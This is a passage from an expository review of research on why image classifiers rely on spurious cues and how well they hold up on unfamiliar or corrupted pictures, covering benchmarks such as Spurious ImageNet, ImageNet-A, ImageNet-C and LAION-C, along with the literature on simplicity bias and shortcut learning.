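Neuhaus and colleagues distinguish two kinds of harm. One, which they call spurious class extension, occurs when a feature triggers a label even though the object is absent, as with the empty bird feeder. The classifiers also labelled graffiti "freight car", and eucalyptus and other plants "koala". Ordinary test accuracy may not reveal this problem, because a test set of labelled objects may contain few pictures of graffiti without a freight car.

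The other kind of harm comes from a spurious shared feature, such as the water jet that accompanies both fireboats and fountains. The jet biases classifiers towards labelling many photographs of fountains "fireboat", which does lower test accuracy. The two harms can occur together. Hummingbird feeders have parts that imitate flowers, and flowers also appear in photographs of bees. The classifiers labelled photographs of bees on a feeder "hummingbird", although "bee" is one of the available labels.

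To show these effects without masks or noise, Neuhaus and colleagues searched the 9 million photographs in the Open Images collection for those with high values of α. They used the results to build Spurious ImageNet, a test set with 75 photographs for each of 100 labels. Two people had to agree that each photograph showed the spurious feature but not the object, and at least two of four classifiers had to give it the wrong label.

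A model's score for a label is the chance that it gives the label a higher probability on a random validation photograph of the object than on a random photograph showing only the feature. A score of 1 means the model always ranks the photograph of the object higher, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The table gives the average score over the 100 labels for models trained only on the 1,000 ImageNet labels, and for the same designs trained first on the full ImageNet collection, which has roughly 21,000 labels.

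| Model | 1,000 labels only | 21,000 labels first |
|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-L (CNN) | 0.803 | 0.910 |
| EfficientNetV2-L (CNN) | 0.851 | 0.893 |
| ViT-B (transformer) | 0.850 | 0.917 |
| DeiT3-S (transformer) | 0.851 | 0.845 |

The longer list usually helps, probably because it has separate labels for objects such as flags, bird feeders and eucalyptus. But for "flagpole", "bakery", "wing" and "pole", scores could still be as low as 0.5 after the final training on 1,000 labels. A transformer first trained on image-text pairs, as CLIP was, scored 0.912. Neuhaus and colleagues found no strong advantage for transformers over CNNs.

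A high score doesn't mean the feature has stopped causing errors, because the score depends only on the ranking. The ConvNeXt-L with the longer training scored 0.93 on "quill", yet it gave that label to more than 70% of the photographs that showed handwriting and no quill. For "puck", a model mislabelled all 75 photographs. Neuhaus and colleagues explain that the puck in the training photographs is tiny or out of view, so models have learned to recognise ice hockey instead. In *Hard ImageNet*, Moayeri, Singla and Feizi (2022) found a similar pattern in 15 labels with very strong spurious cues. The objects were smaller and less central than in an easier set of photographs, and models relied more on the cues.

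The test set also makes the errors look more common than they are, because every photograph in it had already misled at least two classifiers. In a small check that avoids this problem, Neuhaus and colleagues collected 30 photographs without using a model to choose them: ten of bird feeders, ten of canals or buildings without gondolas, and ten of US flags without flagpoles. The classifier they had searched labelled 6 of the feeders "hummingbird", 8 of the canal scenes "gondola" and 7 of the flags "flagpole". The check covered only one model, which had the lowest score on Spurious ImageNet, and few photographs, but it shows that the errors don't depend on the filtering.

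They also used an image generator to add the feature to other pictures. Adding graffiti, for example, could change the label to "freight car" with high confidence. But they guided the generator to increase both the feature and the probability of the new label, so other small changes may have contributed.

### Does the training data matter more than the method?

Wang, Moayeri and colleagues (2022), in *Spuriosity Rankings*, used the 630 spurious features to sort ordinary photographs. For a given label, they calculated:

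spuriosity = average over the label's spurious features of (f_j − mean of f_j) / standard deviation of f_j

The mean and standard deviation are taken over photographs with that label. A photograph of an otter gets a high value if the otter is in water and a low value if it is on land. For each of the 357 labels, 89 models were tested on the ten validation photographs with the highest spuriosity and the ten with the lowest. All the models were less accurate when the cues were absent, by between 10 and 30 points.

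The difference in accuracy varied more between labels than between models, with a variance 3.1 times as large. Models also tended to have large differences on the same labels, with an average correlation of 0.69 between pairs of models. Wang and colleagues conclude that a model's training data influences this bias far more than its training method.

The conclusion is plausible, but the experiment hardly varied the training data, since all the models except the CLIP ones were trained on ImageNet. All the models were also tested on the same 20 photographs per label. If a few photographs of otters on land are hard to classify for another reason, perhaps because the otter is small, every model will show a larger difference for otters, which raises both the variance between labels and the correlation between models.

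The Spurious ImageNet scores allow a more direct comparison between the effect of the training data and that of the model's design and training method. Training first on 21,000 labels raised ConvNeXt-L's score by 0.107. Among models trained only on the 1,000 labels, and without adversarial training for robustness, scores ranged from 0.748 for ResNet-101 to 0.882 for VOLO-D5, a transformer. Design and training method together can apparently matter about as much as the data.

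For 15.7% of the labels, models were more accurate when the spurious cues were absent. The largest difference was for "car wheel", where accuracy was 54.2 points lower on photographs with strong cues. The cue is the body of the car, and a photograph of a whole car may well be labelled as a type of car. Wang and colleagues found that 63.8% of the spurious features were core features of some other label. Flowers, for example, are spurious for "monarch butterfly" and core for "daisy".

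Some of these answers are wrong only according to the official label. For the five labels with the most extreme results of this kind, 80% of the photographs with the strongest cues contained objects from more than one label, compared with 8% of those with the weakest. A classifier that answers "sports car" for a photograph of a sports car and its wheels has correctly named an object in the photograph, even if the official label is different.

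### Human judgement and the model searched

Salient ImageNet classifies features as core or spurious by majority vote, and close votes can lead to inconsistent results. Four of the five features for "groom" had similar top photographs and heat maps, but workers judged three of them spurious and one core. Three of these four decisions were by 3 votes to 2. Core features are also about seven times as common as spurious ones, so rare mistakes add up. If workers wrongly marked 2% of 4,370 core features as spurious, they would add 87 false entries to a catalogue of 630.

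Missing entries are probably a bigger problem. Salient ImageNet lists no spurious feature for 46 of the 100 labels in Spurious ImageNet, including hummingbird, koala and freight car. A label's absence from a catalogue is therefore weak evidence that classifiers use no spurious cues for it.

Each catalogue also comes from a single adversarially trained ResNet-50 that classifies only about 57% or 58% of the validation photographs correctly. Many of the cues clearly affect other models too, as the 89-model comparison and the Spurious ImageNet scores show. But the searches can't find cues that only better models use. They may also miss texture cues, since Kim and colleagues found that strong adversarial training greatly increased a ResNet-50's shape bias on cue-conflict images.

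Workers can identify only the spurious features they can see and recognise. Singla and Feizi acknowledge that their method may not find cues without a particular location in the picture, such as a person's gender or race. The scattered pixels that Carter and colleagues found sufficient for a label would be equally hard to catalogue, because a worker would have no object to name. Even a clear heat map can be misleading, since a feature that is active over the water may also depend on the duck beside it.

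### Searches on newer models

Many ImageNet photographs contain little background that a classifier could use as a cue. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) reports that in a large share of the validation photographs, the box around the object covers more than 160 of the 196 squares that a vision transformer processes. Newer searches therefore often also use photographs from outside ImageNet. Most of these searches test multimodal language models.

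Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2025), in *SpurLens*, replaced the human judges with other models:

1. GPT-4 lists things that often appear with an object, such as a road with a fire hydrant.
2. An object detector ranks photographs by how clearly each of these things appears.
3. The model under test answers yes-or-no questions about whether the object is present, for the photographs at the top and bottom of the ranking.

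Llama 3.2 recognised 96% of fire hydrants in street scenes and 83% in unusual places such as a warehouse. It also reported a hydrant 7 times as often in street scenes without one as in unrelated pictures. Removing the cues lowered GPT-4o-mini's average recognition on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, from 88.0% to 67.6%.

These averages use the most influential cue found for each object, so they overstate the effect of a typical one. Four of the five models date from 2024 or earlier, and the fifth, Qwen-3.5-9B, is a small model from 2026, so we don't know how large the effect is in the strongest current systems. The method also covers only cues that GPT-4 can name and a detector can find, so Hosseini and colleagues excluded cues like "sunlight".

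*DASH* (2025) describes a method that starts from a model's errors instead of a list of cues. It searches ReLAION-5B, a very large collection of web images, for pictures in which a vision-language model reports an object that a detector cannot find. A language model writes some of the queries, and others are images generated to cause this error. The method then retrieves similar pictures to see whether the error recurs, and groups the pictures that cause it.

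### Goldfish, syringe and strawberry

Neither Singla and Feizi nor Neuhaus and colleagues discuss goldfish, syringes or strawberries in the text of their papers. SpurLens reuses the 100 labels of Spurious ImageNet, which don't include goldfish. The extended Salient ImageNet has five features for every label, including these three, but the main text of *Spuriosity Rankings* doesn't report how workers judged those features.

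Even a complete catalogue of spurious features might not explain why a classifier labels a damaged picture of a dog "goldfish". The cause may be an insufficient feature such as the colour orange, which goldfish have but which isn't enough to identify one. Workers would call that feature core if its heat map fell on the fish, just as all five called the legs of a barn spider core. Neuhaus and colleagues' procedure would also miss such features, because it keeps only components that show something other than the labelled object.

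Their search of Open Images could be adapted to fill this gap. A researcher could sort the photographs by a core component of "goldfish", remove those that contain a goldfish, and check which of the rest the classifier still labels "goldfish". A search like the one in *DASH* could also find such cases, since it starts from the wrong answer and doesn't require the cause to be spurious.

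## Tests on unfamiliar photographs and corrupted images

Researchers can test a classifier without having a particular cue in mind, by collecting photographs it gets wrong or by damaging ordinary photographs in fixed ways and counting the mistakes. These tests cover many more kinds of picture than the experiments with masks and textures, but they usually reveal less about why the classifier chose a particular label.

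### Unedited photographs that fooled ResNet-50

Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, collected 7,500 unedited photographs that ResNet-50 gets wrong, and called the set ImageNet-A. They used 200 of the 1,000 labels, chosen so that confusing any two would be a serious mistake. They then filtered photographs from Flickr, the nature website iNaturalist and other sites:

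1. Two ResNet-50s labelled ten crops of each photograph, and the researchers deleted the photograph if any crop got the right label.
2. They also deleted it if either network gave the right label a probability above 15%.
3. They allowed each confusion, such as Persian cat with lynx, at most 15 times.
4. From the rest, they picked clear photographs with only one labelled object by hand.

They started with 81,413 photographs of dragonflies and kept 80, about one in a thousand, although they could have kept hundreds more.

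A classifier's error rate on ImageNet-A therefore doesn't describe its performance on ordinary photographs. The two networks used to filter the images get nearly all of them wrong because the images were selected that way. The mix of errors is also artificial, because the third step makes common confusions look no more common than rare ones, and the choice of labels leaves out most mild confusions.

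The set is more useful for testing whether other classifiers make the same mistakes. A ResNeXt-50, a CNN similar to ResNet-50, correctly labelled 89.2% of ordinary photographs with these 200 labels, but only 1.3% of ImageNet-A. A later version of the paper reports 1.8% for AlexNet, 2.2% for a newly trained ResNet-50, 6.1% for ResNet-152 and 28.2% for the transformer DeiT-B. Guessing would give 0.5%. Other networks clearly share many of the errors made by the two networks used to select the photographs. But the filter favours models that differ from ResNet-50, so DeiT-B's lead may partly reflect that difference.

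### A dragonfly labelled "banana"

ResNet-50 labelled one of these photographs, of a candle, "jack-o'-lantern" with 99.94% probability, although it showed no pumpkin or carved face. Both filtering networks chose among only 200 labels. If this probability came from one of them, it might have been lower had the network chosen among all 1,000.

The network also labelled a dragonfly "banana", which Hendrycks and colleagues described as "presumably due to a nearby yellow shovel". They could have tested this guess by recolouring the shovel. The later version of the paper does test the effect of colour on one picture. A classifier labelled the picture "banana" with high confidence, but gave the right label after the researchers changed its colours. So colour can contribute to this wrong label, though one picture doesn't show how often it does.

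Other errors also followed patterns. Shadows on the ground often led to "sundial", thick vertical and horizontal bars to "rocking chair", and many thin lines to "harvestman", a long-legged relative of spiders. Bars are a real part of a rocking chair, so this looks like an insufficient feature rather than a spurious one. However, the researchers found these patterns by looking through errors. Measuring how strongly bars favour "rocking chair" would also require counting the pictures with bars that the classifier labels correctly.

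Small changes in a scene could also produce unrelated labels. Classifiers labelled different pictures of the same swimming alligator "cliff", "lynx" and "fox squirrel". Some other errors are less serious than they look. Classifiers often labelled cars and vans as limousines, because the 200 labels include no ordinary car or van.

### Confident labels for objects outside the list

The later version of the paper adds a second set, ImageNet-O, which contains photographs of things that none of the 1,000 labels describes. The researchers kept a photograph only if ResNet-50 gave it one of those labels with high confidence. The 200 labels they selected for this set include goldfish, syringe and strawberry, but the list doesn't show how many photographs received each label.

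Accuracy can't be measured on these photographs because no label is correct for them, so the researchers mix them with ordinary photographs and rank them all by the classifier's confidence, lowest first. The score is the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 100% if all the unfamiliar objects come first and about 16.7% if the order is random. ResNet-50 scored 16.2%, ResNet-152 18.0% and DeiT-B 24.8%.

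ResNet-50's score isn't very informative, because the researchers selected photographs on which it was confident. They didn't use DeiT-B to select photographs, but its confidence was also a poor guide to which objects were unfamiliar. Bendale and Boult's test didn't use this filter either, and many wrong answers still passed its threshold, so the filtering doesn't fully explain the problem.

### Sheep in unusual places

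Janelle Shane described similar errors in March 2018 on her blog, AI Weirdness. Microsoft's image-recognition service tagged pictures of green hillsides with "sheep" when there were none. The systems she tried also often mislabelled sheep in unusual places. They labelled sheep indoors as cats, sheep in people's arms as dogs, and goats in trees as birds or giraffes. They labelled sheep painted orange as flowers.

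Shane suggests that the systems combine fur-like texture with the surroundings, so they identify fur in a green field as a sheep and fur in a kitchen as a cat. This agrees with the background experiments, but her observations are informal, since she was collecting funny mistakes and gives no counts. Her examples come from Microsoft's service and from NeuralTalk2, a program that writes captions, and neither picks one label from the ImageNet list. A controlled test would paste the same sheep into pictures of a field and a kitchen, much as Xiao and colleagues did with their cut-out objects.

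### Fifteen kinds of damage

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, created ImageNet-C by damaging the ImageNet validation photographs in 15 ways, each at five levels of severity. The damage includes three kinds of noise, four kinds of blur, snow, frost, fog, brightness changes, contrast changes, pixelation, JPEG compression, and an "elastic" change that stretches or squeezes small regions. The elastic change is the closest to a warped dog's face, though it affects the whole picture.

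Some corruptions do more harm than others, so Hendrycks and Dietterich compare each classifier with AlexNet:

corruption error = (E_1 + E_2 + … + E_5) / (A_1 + A_2 + … + A_5)

Here E_1 to E_5 are the classifier's top-1 error rates at the five levels, and A_1 to A_5 are AlexNet's. The average over all 15 corruptions is the mean corruption error. A relative version first subtracts each model's error rate on intact photographs, E_0 or A_0, so it measures only the additional errors:

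relative corruption error = ((E_1 − E_0) + … + (E_5 − E_0)) / ((A_1 − A_0) + … + (A_5 − A_0))

Suppose AlexNet misclassifies 40% of intact photographs and 80% of foggy ones, and a newer model misclassifies 20% and 62%. The newer model's corruption error is 62 / 80, or 77.5%, because it makes fewer errors than AlexNet on foggy photographs. But its relative corruption error is 42 / 40, or 105%, because fog adds 42 points to its error rate and only 40 to AlexNet's.

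The real results for ResNet-50 were very similar.

| Model (all CNNs) | Error on intact photographs | Mean corruption error | Mean relative corruption error |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5% | 100% | 100% |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 76.7% | 105.0% |
| DenseNet-121 | 25.6% | 73.4% | 92.8% |
| ResNeXt-101 | 21.0% | 62.2% | 80.1% |

Hendrycks and Dietterich conclude that robustness barely changed from AlexNet to ResNet, and that most of the apparent gain came from better accuracy on intact photographs. DenseNet-121 makes slightly more errors than ResNet-50 on intact photographs but fewer on damaged ones, so performance on damaged photographs doesn't depend only on accuracy on intact ones.

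They also made short sequences in which a photograph changes very slightly between frames. In the sequences that changed scale, ResNet-18's top label differed between neighbouring frames 15.6% of the time. Like the alligator's changing labels, this suggests that quite mild damage can change a classifier's answer.

### New distortions for models trained on the web

ImageNet-C was a test of unfamiliar damage because ImageNet contains few blurred or noisy photographs. Many later models learned from large collections of web images, such as LAION. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) easily found pictures in LAION that resembled the corruptions in ImageNet-C. A good score may therefore mean only that a model has already seen this kind of damage. *LAION-C* also reports that scores on ImageNet-C have levelled off among recent models.

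They designed six artificial distortions that should be rare even on the web:

- **Mosaic** replaces each small tile of the picture with another photograph of similar average colour.
- **Glitched** shifts parts of the picture sideways and separates the colour channels.
- **Vertical lines** redraws the picture as short, bent line segments.
- **Geometric shapes** covers it with hundreds of overlapping squares, circles and stars.
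- **Stickers** scatters between 100 and 1,200 small patches from other ImageNet photographs over it.
- **Luminance checkerboard** makes neighbouring squares of a grid much lighter or darker.

The test has 16 broad categories, such as dog, fish, fruit and tool, with 273 photographs in each. Each distortion has five levels, and applying every distortion at every level to every photograph gives 131,040 distorted pictures.

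To check that these pictures are less familiar, Li and colleagues compared the features that a CLIP model computed for each collection. The distance from LAION was about 70 for LAION-C and 40 for ImageNet-C. They also note that models do worse on LAION-C, but this is weaker evidence, since a picture can be hard because most of the object is hidden, and at the highest level the stickers cover about 92% of it.

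The pictures still contain usable information. A large transformer, ViT-H, classified 24.6% of the sticker pictures and 51.2% of the vertical-line pictures correctly. After further training on other photographs with the same distortions, it classified 67.4% and 93.6% correctly. Li and colleagues don't recommend this training as a fix, and suspect the retrained model uses features that people would not.

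LAION-C may not stay unfamiliar to classifiers for long, because its images are public and a later collection of web images could include them. The researchers ask others not to train on the set except for analysis.

### Nineteen people against the best models

Nineteen people also took the test in a laboratory, completing 11,400 trials. They saw each picture for 2.5 seconds and then had 2 seconds to click on one of 16 icons. The table gives accuracy averaged over the five levels. EVA-G and EVA02-L, both transformers, were the best models.

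| Distortion | Best person | Average person | EVA-G | EVA02-L | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 58.0% | 50.8% | 48.8% | 53.6% | 28.0% |
| Vertical lines | 55.3% | 43.6% | 53.6% | 58.2% | 18.8% |
| Glitched | 78.7% | 71.0% | 70.8% | 78.2% | 20.8% |
| Luminance checkerboard | 63.4% | 53.1% | 97.2% | 93.6% | 23.4% |
| Geometric shapes | 40.4% | 34.3% | 81.0% | 76.4% | 21.2% |
| Stickers | 35.7% | 29.1% | 53.4% | 40.6% | 7.0% |
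| Average | 55.2% | 47.0% | 67.5% | 66.8% | 19.9% |

Li and colleagues conclude that the best models now match or outperform the best human observers. The table supports this on average, but EVA02-L and the best people are about equal on the first three distortions, and almost all of the lead comes from the last three. Each participant seems to have seen only two of the six distortions, so the best person may differ from row to row, and each row probably gives the best of about six people.

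The models' large leads on stickers and shapes may not mean that they recognise hidden objects better. Li and colleagues suggest that some models use the background that is still visible when stickers cover nearly all of the object. A model that relies heavily on spurious features could then score higher for robustness than one that needs to see the object. The models also had an advantage over the people because they had trained on ImageNet photographs and could learn what usually surrounds each object.

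Li and colleagues also suggest that EVA's training on partly hidden pictures may have helped. Such training is evidently not enough by itself, because BEiT-v2-L learned in a similar way and got 43.8% of the sticker pictures right but only 11.8% of those with geometric shapes.

### Two classifiers with the same accuracy

All these accuracy scores count every wrong label equally. For the dog with the damaged face, it matters whether the wrong label is another breed or "syringe", and how confident the classifier is. Suppose two classifiers label the same 100 blurred photographs of beagles and make the same number of mistakes. They get the same accuracy score, even if one mistakes the beagles for other breeds and the other mistakes them for syringes.

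| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| "Beagle" | 60 | 60 |
| Another breed | 36 | 5 |
| A label unrelated to dogs | 4 | 35 |
| Wrong answers with a probability above 90% | 2 | 30 |

Classifiers A and B both have an accuracy of 60%. But A mostly confuses similar dogs and is rarely confident when it's wrong, while B often gives unrelated labels with high confidence.

ImageNet-C's error rate doesn't distinguish classifier A from classifier B, because naming the wrong breed and answering "syringe" count as equal errors. LAION-C's broad categories partly solve this, since naming the wrong breed is no longer an error, but calling a dog a cat still counts the same as calling it a tool. Scoring the same answers with both fine labels and broad categories would separate these cases better. With broad categories, A's accuracy would rise from 60% to 96%, and B's only from 60% to 65%. Jain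 and colleagues' WordNet comparison goes further by measuring how far each new label was from the old one, and it could be applied to any of these test sets.

Combining specific labels into broad categories can change the recorded answer. Li and colleagues score each category by averaging the probabilities of all its labels. Suppose 50 dog labels hold 80% of the probability and five fish labels hold the other 20%. The averages are 1.6% for dog and 4% for fish, so the recorded answer is "fish", although the classifier gave dogs four times as much probability. This matters little for clear pictures, but the scoring could add unrelated errors on heavily distorted ones.

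Confidence needs its own measure, and Hendrycks and Dietterich chose not to use probabilities in theirs because models differ in how well their probabilities match their accuracy. Hendrycks and colleagues measured exactly this mismatch on ImageNet-A:

calibration error = √(average of (accuracy at confidence c − c)²)

If a classifier is 95% confident but only 5% accurate on half of the pictures, and 50% confident and 50% accurate on the other half, its calibration error is √(0.5 × 0.9²), or about 0.64. A perfectly calibrated classifier scores 0.

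On ImageNet-A, however, most of the CNNs get almost nothing right because of how the researchers chose the photographs, so the CNNs' calibration error mainly measures how high their probabilities are. Even a classifier that is well calibrated on ordinary photographs would look badly calibrated on these. The measure also doesn't distinguish a confident "lynx" for a Persian cat from a confident "candle".

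### Almost every noisy picture is a bottle

Damaged pictures can also make a network repeat the same few labels, as the half-blackened photographs did with "maze" and "crossword puzzle". Geirhos, Temme and colleagues (2018) found this with other kinds of damage in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*. They tested ResNet-152, VGG-19 and GoogLeNet on twelve image changes, including noise, blur, low contrast and rotation. In 82,880 trials, people saw the same kinds of picture for a fifth of a second each.

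They measured how evenly the answers were spread over 16 categories with entropy:

H = −(p_1 × log2(p_1) + … + p_16 × log2(p_16))

Here p_k is the share of answers in category k. H is 4 bits when an observer's answers are spread evenly over all 16 categories, 1 bit when they are split evenly between two, and zero when they all fall in one. The test had the same number of pictures in each category, so a low H means a bias towards certain answers.

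As the pictures got worse, people's answers stayed fairly evenly spread across the categories, while the networks' answers became concentrated in a few. With strong noise, ResNet-152 labelled almost every picture "bottle". A classifier that always answers "bottle" gets 6.25% right, the same as one that guesses at random, so accuracy alone can't distinguish the two.

An earlier version of the study, *Comparing deep neural networks against humans* (Geirhos, Janssen and colleagues, 2017), found that AlexNet and GoogLeNet also almost always answered "bottle" under strong noise. Much weaker noise had already reduced VGG-16's accuracy from 89.9% to 44.0%, while the average accuracy of five people fell from 80.5% to 75.1%.

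The favoured categories didn't match the label frequencies in the training data, as they might if a network with no useful information fell back on the most common labels. They also usually differed between networks and between kinds of damage. The noise must therefore affect the features in some particular way. It's unclear why three different networks all favoured "bottle". The pictures were also grey and low in contrast, so noise may not be the only cause.

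With phase noise, which disrupts how the patterns in a picture line up, ResNet-152 favoured "dog" and "bird". The scoring may have contributed. In the 2018 study, Geirhos and colleagues added up the probabilities of all the labels in each category, and ImageNet has many more labels for dogs and birds than for bottles. If damage spreads the probability thinly over all the labels, the categories with the most labels get the highest totals. This can't explain the "bottle" answers, because that category covers few labels.

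### Whether people and models fail on the same pictures

If a distortion simply destroyed the information in some pictures, people and models should fail on largely the same ones. Li and colleagues tested this with error consistency:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two observers agree on a picture if both get it right or both get it wrong. The statistic κ compares how often they agree with how often they would agree by chance, given their accuracies. It is 1 if they fail on exactly the same pictures and 0 if they agree no more often than chance. The highest κ values between people and models on LAION-C were only about 0.4. The researchers conclude that models have become more accurate without becoming more human-like.

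That is plausible, but κ can't reach 1 when one observer is more accurate than the other. On average, EVA-G got 67.5% right and people got 47.0%. Even if EVA-G had been right on every picture that people got right, they would have agreed on only 79.5% of the pictures. Chance agreement is about 49%, so the highest possible κ is about 0.60, and a value of 0.4 is about two-thirds of that.

We also don't know how consistent people are with one another on these pictures, because only one person saw each. κ doesn't depend on which wrong answer an observer gave, so if a person takes a distorted dog for a cat and a model calls it a tool, they count as agreeing.

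### Models that answer in words

Li and colleagues also gave 48,000 of the distorted pictures to two vision-language models from 2024. GPT-4o got 54.1% right and Gemini 1.5 Pro 50.2%, better than the average person but worse than the best people. On the luminance checkerboard, GPT-4o got 80.1% right and Gemini 84.4%. Gemini got only 34.9% of the mosaics right, compared with 50.8% for the average person. Newer models have since replaced both, so these figures don't describe the best current systems.

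Some of their errors resemble those of fixed-label classifiers. Gemini called a slightly glitched dog a bird, citing orange feathers and a wattle, and called a chair in a mosaic a fruit, citing red and green colours. When stickers covered a picture, both models tended to name what was on the stickers instead of the object behind them, much as CNNs named the texture in cue-conflict images. Changing the picture would again be a better test of the causes than reading the models' explanations, because a model can produce a plausible reason that had no effect on its answer.

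It's harder to say whether the lack of a "none of these" label matters for such models. They can write that a picture is too damaged to recognise, but the instructions in this test told them to choose one of the 16 categories and to guess if unsure. Their scores therefore measure how well they guess under a restriction they don't normally have. The people in the laboratory were also limited to the 16 icons. Giving the models the same pictures with "I can't tell" as an allowed answer would show how many of the unrelated labels came from the instructions.

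## Why training picks these features, and why a wrong answer can be confident

Counting a classifier's mistakes doesn't explain why training settled on cues that fail elsewhere, or how the classifier can be almost certain of a label unrelated to the picture. Researchers have mostly studied these two problems separately, the first by looking at how networks learn and the second by looking at what networks do with inputs far from the training data.

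### An orange dog in an invented dataset

Training changes a classifier's weights to raise the probability of the correct label on the training photographs. The classifier starts relying on easily learned cues sooner than on harder ones, even if the easy cues are sometimes wrong.

Suppose 1,000 photographs each show a goldfish or a dog. The colour feature is +1 for an orange animal and −1 for any other, and it points to the right label in 950 photographs. The outline feature is +0.1 for a fish shape and −0.1 for a dog shape, and it is always right. The small values represent a feature to which the network responds only weakly. The classifier calculates

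score = w_colour × colour + w_outline × outline

and answers "goldfish" if the score is positive. Both weights start at zero, and each training step adds this amount to a weight:

change = average over the photographs of (1 − P) × s

Here P is the probability of the correct label, and s is the size of the feature, counted as negative if the feature points to the wrong label.

At first P is 0.5 for every photograph. The colour weight therefore rises by 0.5 × (0.95 − 0.05) = 0.45, and the outline weight by 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. After this single step the classifier is 95% accurate, almost entirely because of colour.

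Colour then slows down the learning of outlines. When the colour weight reaches about 2.9, P is about 95% for most photographs. The average of 1 − P has fallen from 0.5 to about 0.1, so the outline weight grows only a fifth as fast as at the start. It takes more than 2,000 steps to overtake the colour weight. If training stopped after 500 steps, the classifier would give an orange dog a probability of almost 90% of being a goldfish.

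With unlimited training, the outline would come to have the most influence on the model's answer, because it is the only feature that is never wrong. It would have had the most influence from the first step if its values had been +1 and −1. So this simple model explains a delay in learning the better feature, which is longer the weaker that feature is.

### Shortcuts and ordinary test sets

This classifier would score 95% on a test set with the same mixture of orange dogs and goldfish, so the test would not reveal the problem. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, call such a rule a shortcut. It works on the training data and on test data of the same kind, but fails when conditions change.

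They show this with a small network that learned to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but when the shapes appeared elsewhere, it did no better than guessing. At least three rules fit the training pictures, based on shape, location, or the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller), and nothing in the data indicates which one people intended.

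Geirhos and colleagues attribute the rule a network learns to its design, training data, measure of error and method of adjusting the weights. A CNN, for example, could not have learned the location rule. The usual measure of error for classifiers, −log(P), makes a network more likely to stop learning once it has found a simple predictor, much as the colour cue slowed the learning of outlines.

They also argue that networks making these mistakes do generalise, but in a way nobody wanted. For example, networks confidently label some abstract patterns "guitar", so what they learned about guitars does carry over to new pictures.

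The concept of a shortcut is useful for describing errors but weak at predicting them, because a cue counts as a shortcut only after it has failed a test. It does imply that a classifier should keep working as long as the cues it uses are intact, so errors made with those cues still present would need another explanation. Missingness bias is probably a partial example of such errors, since the mask itself adds evidence.

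### Networks that ignore the better cue

In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) ran an experiment much like the invented one. They measured a feature's simplicity by the number of straight cuts needed to separate the labels. Their simple feature needed one cut, with negative values for one label and positive values for the other. In their complex features, the two labels alternated in seven bands, which takes six cuts.

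Each example had one simple feature that predicted the correct label 95% of the time and 49 complex features that always did. Six fully connected networks, in which every unit receives all the outputs of the layer before it, reached between 94.0% and 94.9% accuracy on new examples. When the researchers scrambled the simple feature, accuracy fell to about 50%, no better than guessing. When they left the simple feature out of the training data, the same kinds of network learned the complex features and reached 100% accuracy.

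So the better cues were learnable. Longer training would probably not have helped, though. The networks got between 98.4% and 99.9% of their training examples right, so they must have fitted most of the exceptions to the simple cue. They had evidently memorised these exceptions, since fitting them didn't help with new examples. Once a network has memorised the exceptions, little training error remains to make it learn a better feature. In the invented dataset, a classifier that could memorise its 50 exceptions might never learn the outline.

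Shah and colleagues found the same preference in CNNs. They joined handwritten digits to small photographs, always pairing a zero with a car and a one with a truck. ResNet-50 and three other CNNs used only the digit. Swapping the photographs at random left their logits essentially unchanged, although GoogLeNet could tell the cars from the trucks 95.4% of the time given only the photographs. Such a network stays just as confident when the digit and the photograph contradict each other.

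They also proved a version of the result for a network with one hidden layer. Under specified conditions on the amount of data, the starting weights and the step size, training gives a large weight to the simple feature and hardly changes the weight of an equally reliable complex one. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, point out that such studies used partly artificial data because there was no general, rigorous definition of a feature. They provide a definition and establish the bias more thoroughly, but again only for networks with one hidden layer, whereas ResNet-50 has dozens of layers.

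The extreme version of the claim, that a network uses only its simplest cue, doesn't fit ImageNet classifiers. If it were true of ResNet-50, weakening any other cue would leave the network's accuracy unchanged. But Burgert and colleagues lowered its accuracy both by weakening texture and by breaking up local shape. The extreme version probably fails partly because a single simple cue can separate two labels but not 1,000. A milder version, that training gives complex features less weight than their reliability justifies, is still plausible. It would be less plausible if experiments showed that networks regularly learn a complex cue even when an equally reliable simple one is present.

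Removing the shortcuts from a dataset might not remove the bias. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) argues that this bias can do harm even when the data is balanced and has no obvious shortcut, because some groups of pictures are more complex for a model than others. ImageNet has roughly equal numbers of photographs for most labels, but that doesn't make the labels equally easy to learn.

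### Reliable cues and available cues

"Simple" covers only some of the reasons why a cue may be easy to learn. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, separate a cue's predictivity, which is how often it indicates the right label, from its availability, which is how easily a network can extract it. They raised availability by making a feature larger in the input, and lowered it by passing the feature through extra layers that a network has to undo. Then they calculated

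shortcut bias = network's reliance on the shortcut − best possible classifier's reliance on it

The subtraction matters because even an ideal classifier may give some weight to the less reliable cue, since using two imperfect cues can work better than using one.

In one experiment, the better cue was right 90% of the time and the shortcut 85%, but the shortcut was 64 times as large. Networks relied on the shortcut more than the best classifier would, and this bias was stronger in networks with more layers.

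Hermann and colleagues also analysed very wide two-layer networks. Their result says that a network with ReLU units (which replace negative numbers with zero) is more sensitive to the feature with the larger value of

a × μ

where a is the feature's size and μ rises with its reliability. A cue that is right 95% of the time has a μ of 1.64, and one that is right 99% of the time has a μ of 2.33. The less reliable cue therefore has more influence once it is more than about 1.4 times as large. A cue that is never wrong would have an infinite μ, so the formula can't be applied to the outlines in the invented dataset. Networks without ReLUs or similar units show no such bias in this analysis, which fits the invented classifier, whose preference for colour was only temporary.

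The proof relies on several approximations. Also, in its measure of sensitivity, the two features are equal up to the eighth derivative and differ only at the ninth. The proof therefore gives the direction of the bias but little information about its size, so we need the experiments to estimate that.

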